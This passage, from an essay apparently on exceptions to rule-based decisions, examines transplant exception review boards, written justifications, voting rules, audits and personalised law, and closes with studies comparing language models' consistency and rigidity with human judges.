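| First requests approved | 88.2% | 80.9% |
| First requests approved by computer | 20.3% | 32.1% |
| Renewals approved by computer | 26.4% | 69.3% |
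| Average time to a decision | 5.7 days | 4.1 days |
| Transplants per 100 patient-years, no exception | 49 | 71 |
| Transplants per 100 patient-years, liver-cancer exception | 70 | 57 |
| Transplants per 100 patient-years, other exception | 91 | 105 |

Approvals of initial requests reviewed by people fell from roughly 85% to 73%. This does not necessarily mean the national board became stricter, because more of the easy cases were now decided by computer. Patients without exceptions gained most, with their share of all transplants rising from 67% to 81%. But it is unclear how much of the change came from the board, because nearly all of the later period fell during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the network began distributing livers by distance from the donor's hospital in February 2020.

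Regional gaps in approval rates seem to have narrowed. In 2014–15, the regions approved between 75.8% and 93.5% of all requests, according to Prentice. *Median MELD at Transplant Around the Donor Hospital Two-Year Monitoring Report* (Schumacher, 2025) gives a range of 73.4% to 85.7% for first requests in 2022–24. The older figures include appeals and renewals, so the two ranges are not strictly comparable. Reviewers now come from all over the country, so the remaining gaps probably reflect chance and the kinds of requests hospitals submit.

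Approval still depends on the type of case. In 2022–24 the board for adult liver cancer approved 83% of first requests, the children's board 67% and the board for other adult conditions 52%. This last board had approved only 44% in the previous two years, so an unusual patient's chances may have depended partly on when the hospital applied.

Access can still be unequal when exceptions are approved consistently. Cannon, MacLennan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to Account for Social Determinants of Health in Non-HCC MELD Exceptions*, divided the country into 304 hospital areas. In 138 of them, patients with exceptions for conditions other than liver cancer were more likely to get a transplant than patients without exceptions, and no more likely to die waiting. Those areas had better community health on average, so the extra priority tended to go where people were already better off.

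Until June 2022, equally urgent patients at neighbouring hospitals could also get different exception scores, because each hospital had its own median. The network now calculates the median around the donor's hospital, which puts patients competing for the same liver on the same scale. Canadian provinces still differ widely. Only Ontario has specific criteria for giving extra points for severe itching, according to *Evaluation and management of primary sclerosing cholangitis patients awaiting liver transplantation*.

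### Whether exception scores match the danger

A board can be consistent and still give too many points. *The Accuracy of Nonstandardized MELD/PELD Score Exceptions* covers 2,026 American children, 58% of whom got an exception before leaving the waiting list. Among children with the same priority score, those whose score came from blood tests were almost nine times as likely to die before a transplant as those whose score came from an exception.

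The study also used the c-index to measure how well each score ranked the children by risk. The c-index is roughly the chance that, of two children, the one who dies sooner had the higher score. Random ranking would give 0.5. The blood-test score alone reached 0.843 and the score with exceptions reached 0.763, so the exceptions made the ranking worse at predicting who would die.

Preventing deaths on the list is the main purpose of the ranking but not the only reason for exceptions. A child who has stopped growing, or whose tumour is about to spread beyond the liver, may need a transplant soon without being close to death. The boards may have deliberately accepted some of the lost accuracy to help such children. A ninefold difference is still very large, and the children who waited longer because of it were in greater danger.

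Heart exceptions show a milder version of the same pattern. In each of the two most urgent categories, patients there by exception died at a rate about a quarter lower than patients who met the standard criteria, according to figures in *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?*

Older evidence is more favorable to the boards. Voigt, Zimmerman and colleagues (2004), in *New national liver transplant allocation policy*, studied 1,965 requests from 2002. For conditions without national criteria, 48 of the 324 approved patients died waiting, compared with 25 of the 273 refused. Approved and refused adults with cirrhosis waited about equally long, so the boards seem to have identified the patients in more danger. Gish and colleagues later found the reverse, with refused patients about 32% more likely to die. Both findings can be right, because the boards may approve patients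 at higher risk, and approval then lowers that risk by getting them a transplant sooner.

Voigt and colleagues also found that the score a patient's own doctor requested did not improve predictions of death once they had accounted for the blood tests. They concluded that referring doctors predict death poorly. But doctors choose the score they request partly to move their patient up the list. They asked for the biggest increases for patients with the lowest scores, as one would expect if they were trying to get each patient to the front.

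### Written reasons and lists of grounds

Requiring a written reason for each exception is the easiest way to keep exceptions in check. Daniella Meeker and colleagues (2016) tested this in 47 American primary care practices, where doctors were prescribing antibiotics for colds and similar infections that antibiotics do not help. Some doctors had to type a justification that would stay in the patient's record. Their rate of unnecessary prescriptions fell by 7 percentage points more than that of doctors in the comparison group. The effect had largely faded a year after the requirement ended.

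Nearly every departure from the recommendations in that experiment was a mistake, so anything that discouraged departures helped. Where many exceptions are justified, a form that discourages people from making them will also prevent some that should be made.

The reasons given for an exception also explain less about decisions than one might hope. In *Justifying Nonstandard Exception Requests for Pediatric Liver Transplant Candidates*, Perito, Braun and colleagues (2017) read 1,272 written justifications. Of the 25 most common reasons, 60% had no link to approval or refusal. For 81 children whose hospitals won approval after one refusal, most of the reasons stayed the same, but the median score requested fell from 30 to 25. One child's request was approved after four refusals without any change to the text.

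The national children's board shows signs of similar bargaining. Foutz, Martinez and colleagues (2021), in *The Pediatric National Liver Review Board*, found that the board refused 26% of 799 requests, and that 97% of the refusals were for asking for too many points or giving too little information. Hospitals that appealed usually won, and most commonly asked for fewer points. Here the written reasons open a negotiation about the score, which favours hospitals that know what the board will accept.

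A fixed list of grounds for exceptions leaves less room for bargaining. Under a policy that took effect on 10 December 2025, patients with any of nine diagnoses can get an exception approved automatically if they meet the criteria, according to UPMC's *Denied Candidates for MELD Score Exception Requests for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026). The diagnoses include liver cancer, cystic fibrosis and a clot in the artery that supplies a transplanted liver. Patients who meet the same criteria get the same treatment, and nobody has to write an argument for them. In 2022–24 the computer already approved 84% of renewals.

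A list of exceptions disadvantages patients just outside its criteria and those with a condition that nobody foresaw. In 2020 some survivors of severe Covid-19 developed lasting damage to their bile ducts, and a few needed a new liver. A list completed in 2019 could not have included them. The liver network limits this problem by keeping the review board for everyone the list leaves out, but it then has to pay for both systems.

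### Second reviewers and audits

A second reviewer helps because the patient's own doctor is an advocate. How much it helps depends on the voting rule. Suppose each reviewer independently approves 80% of deserving requests and 30% of undeserving ones. The last column shows how often two identical, deserving requests would get different answers.

| Who must approve | Deserving requests approved | Undeserving requests approved | Identical deserving requests decided differently |
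|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% | 32% |
| Three of five | 94% | 16% | 11% |
| Four of five | 74% | 3% | 39% |

The liver board's four-vote rule is very good at stopping weak requests, but on these numbers it treats deserving patients less consistently than a single reviewer would, and appeals have to correct the inconsistency. A simple majority would be fairer to applicants but would let through five times as many weak requests, to the disadvantage of people further down the list.

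The liver-cancer reviewers seem to respond to relevant facts. UPMC describes an analysis of 4,179 requests that fell outside automatic approval, 84% of which were granted. Refused patients had nearly three times the level of a protein associated with aggressive tumours. Scott Biggins, who took part in the analysis and chairs the national liver committee, thinks this suggests that automation has not gone too far. The finding supports his view, but it doesn't show how the refused patients would have done with a transplant.

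In Britain, a national panel hears appeals for patients who don't meet the usual criteria for a liver transplant. *The UK National Appeals Panel Safely Extends Access to Liver Transplantation* reports that the panel approved nearly nine in ten appeals, and that 90% of the livers transplanted into approved patients were still working after five years. The results again don't show how the patients it turned down would have done if they had been approved.

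Prior review also takes time, which very sick patients may not have. The American heart allocation system therefore gives patients the higher priority as soon as the hospital requests it, and a regional board reviews the request later. *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests* (Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) found that 26% of 11,508 candidates with exception requests received a new heart before the board had received the form. The boards later refused the requests of 174 of these patients.

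For 163 of those hearts, the researchers could reconstruct the waiting list. Without the exceptions, 11,374 other candidates could have been offered the hearts first, or about 70 for each heart. Only one candidate could have received each heart, so far fewer than 11,374 people lost a transplant. But a board cannot take back a heart after the transplant, and Ahn and colleagues argue for reviewing exceptions beforehand. The liver network also once allowed later review. From February 2016, a hospital could override a refusal and answer for it afterward, but only one ever did so deliberately, and Prentice proposed removing the option.

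Audits suit decisions that people make often and can make differently the next time. In the antibiotic trial, some doctors received regular emails showing whether they were among the best performers. Their rate of unnecessary prescribing fell by about 5 percentage points more than the comparison group's, and some of that effect lasted after the emails stopped. Audits can also identify places that deserve a closer look. For example, at some heart centres every candidate had an exception request, while at others none did.

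If a hospital ranks surgeons by how often they override the algorithm's recommendations, surgeons will start making decisions to improve their ranking and will learn to stop noticing unusual patients. An audit should therefore check whether the overrides were right.

### Earned discretion and new rules

Since some judges and doctors override algorithmic recommendations well and others badly, an institution could give more freedom to those with a good record. A 2021 Texas law applies this idea to health insurers. A doctor no longer needs advance approval for a service if the insurer approved at least 90% of the doctor's requests for it over six months. State figures suggested that only about 3% of doctors qualified.

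The law counts records of as few as five requests, and a doctor with five needs all of them approved to reach 90%. A doctor whose requests deserve approval 80% of the time would reach 90% in one period out of three, and a doctor at 95% would miss it almost a quarter of the time. Requiring a longer record distinguishes these doctors better but excludes newcomers and doctors who do rare work. Another drawback is that patients' chances of an exception would depend openly on which doctor they have.

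The remaining method is to identify exceptions that keep recurring and write rules for them, which frees reviewers for unusual cases. The liver network has done this for two decades, giving liver cancer its own points in 2002 and later adding guidance for several rarer conditions. *18 Month Impact of the National Liver Review Board* (Foutz, Noreen and colleagues, 2022) reports that the share of requests a computer could approve rose from 23% to 51% after the national board began.

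A rule can also make a mistake permanent, or at least slow to correct. Unlike a reviewer's bad decision on a single request, a bad rule affects everyone it covers until somebody changes it. Under the old policy, many exception scores started at 22 and rose every three months, whether or not the patient got worse. According to Prentice, this raised the score that everyone else needed for a transplant. Some studies found that cancer patients had too much priority, and in 2015 the network introduced a six-month wait and a ceiling of 34 points.

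### Whether a machine could do the tailoring

Patients' notes contain many facts that once only a person could use. Marco Guevara and colleagues (2024) trained language models to find social problems, such as poor housing or a lack of transport, in doctors' free text. The models identified 93.8% of the patients who had such a problem, while the diagnosis codes in the same records identified 2.0%. A similar model could search liver patients' files for the repeated infections that MELD does not count. It could check everyone on the waiting list, including patients whose hospitals never thought of applying for an exception.

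A language model that reads requests for exceptions still can't use a fact that nobody has written down, so the surgeon has to ask the patient about blood and record the answer. Hospitals can also use language models to write their requests, and if the model that reads them favors certain phrases, hospitals will soon include those phrases in every file.

Some legal scholars would go further and tailor the law itself to individuals. In *Personalized Law* (2021), Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat imagine speed limits based on the driver's skill, drinking ages based on individual risk, and consumer warnings based on what the buyer already knows.

 

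In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett propose that a legislature should state only a goal, such as a certain balance between safety and speed. A machine would then turn that goal into "microdirectives", precise instructions for each person at each moment. For example, a driver would see a limit of 48 miles per hour on the dashboard, calculated for the car, the road and the rain. The limit would give the driver the certainty of a rule and fit the circumstances as well as a standard does.

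Ben-Shahar and Porat answer the objection about equality much as defenders of tailoring do, by arguing that drivers who pose different risks are not like cases. Other objections are harder to answer. If skill brings stricter duties, people may hide their skill or avoid acquiring it. Citizens who live under different rules also lose a shared law that they can discuss and criticise together. Someone still has to choose the goal, and most of the disagreement is about that choice.

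MELD already resembles a small personalised law. It turns the general aim of treating the sickest first into a number for each patient. Officials have revised it several times, but it has needed a review board throughout. Better data would reduce the board's work, but new diseases and treatments keep producing patients whom the current formula does not fit.

### How AI models compare with judges

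In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The experimenters had varied whether precedent supported the conviction and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which had no legal relevance. The judges responded to sympathy, and precedent had no detectable effect on them. GPT-4o did the opposite, and Posner and Saran could not get it to behave like the judges by changing its instructions.

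The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but not the defendant's character, so requiring them to give reasons would not have revealed what influenced their decisions.

In a 2026 follow-up, Posner and Saran tested GPT-5 on a dispute over which state's law governed a car accident. GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer every time, while the 61 federal judges in the original experiment did so about half the time. This result strongly favours the machine if the goal is to treat like cases alike.

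Neither experiment tests tailoring, however, because the sympathetic facts were legally irrelevant and ignoring them was correct. A test of tailoring would need a fact that the rule's wording omits but its purpose makes important, such as the 20% risk of leaving the surgical patient untreated. Matthew DosSantos DiSorbo, Harang Ju and Sinan Aral (2025) came closer to such a test by telling language models to buy flour for no more than $10 and then offering it at $10.01. Most people would pay the extra cent, but the models generally refused. Training the models on people's explanations for such choices brought their decisions much closer to human judgment, including in new situations, which suggests that developers can change this kind of rigidity.

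A model can also give inconsistent advice when the same case is worded differently. Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) made medically unimportant changes to patients' messages, adding typing errors, extra spaces or anxious language. These changes made four models about 7–9% more likely to advise patients to manage the problem at home. Patients who write badly or sound worried would therefore get different advice for the same illness.

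A model can give different answers even when the wording stays the same. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme (2025) put 500 legal disputes to three leading models, repeating each question word for word. The models gave different answers about who should win in between about 11% and 50% of the disputes, depending on the model. These models were from 2024, and the GPT-5 result suggests that newer ones are more consistent, at least where the law gives a clear answer, but exceptions tend to arise where the law is unclear.

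A hospital can measure this kind of noise far more easily in a model than in a surgeon. It can run each request in twenty wordings and send the request to a person if the answers differ. This check would miss any error the model makes in every wording, and if the whole country used one model, that error would disadvantage the same patients every time.

### Exceptions that need an accountable person

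Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in 2019 that in a democracy, those who judge should also be liable to judgment. A juror who convicts a neighbour knows that their positions could one day be reversed. Because this can't happen with a machine, on this view its verdict lacks something even if it is accurate. The argument is strongest for mercy. When a judge spares someone whom the rules would punish, the judge takes responsibility for setting the rules aside, and the public can criticise or remove a judge who abuses that power.

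Eugene Volokh took the other side in *Chief Justice Robots*, also from 2019. He proposed evaluating an AI judge by its output, as one would a human candidate. If experts who do not know the author find its written opinions at least as persuasive as those of good human judges, he sees no reason to refuse its decisions. He considers the process that produced them no more relevant than what goes on inside a human judge's brain. Critics of requiring a human decision-maker can add that delay and inconsistency also cause injustice, and that people who wait years for a human hearing might prefer a quick and accurate machine.

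Persuasiveness is a doubtful test for exceptions, since a well-written opinion can leave out the fact that mattered. The case for having a human decide is also weaker in some settings than in others. A liver patient mainly needs a correct estimate of the danger, and it is not obvious why five volunteers should provide it if a model does so better. But data can't settle how much weight to give a child's growth against an adult's risk of death, and somebody should have to defend that choice.

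Human review does not guarantee that kind of accountability. The liver patient never appears before the five reviewers, although the hospital can appeal and argue its case with the team of nine by telephone. Nobody on the call represents Patient C, who drops from third place to fourth when the exception is granted.
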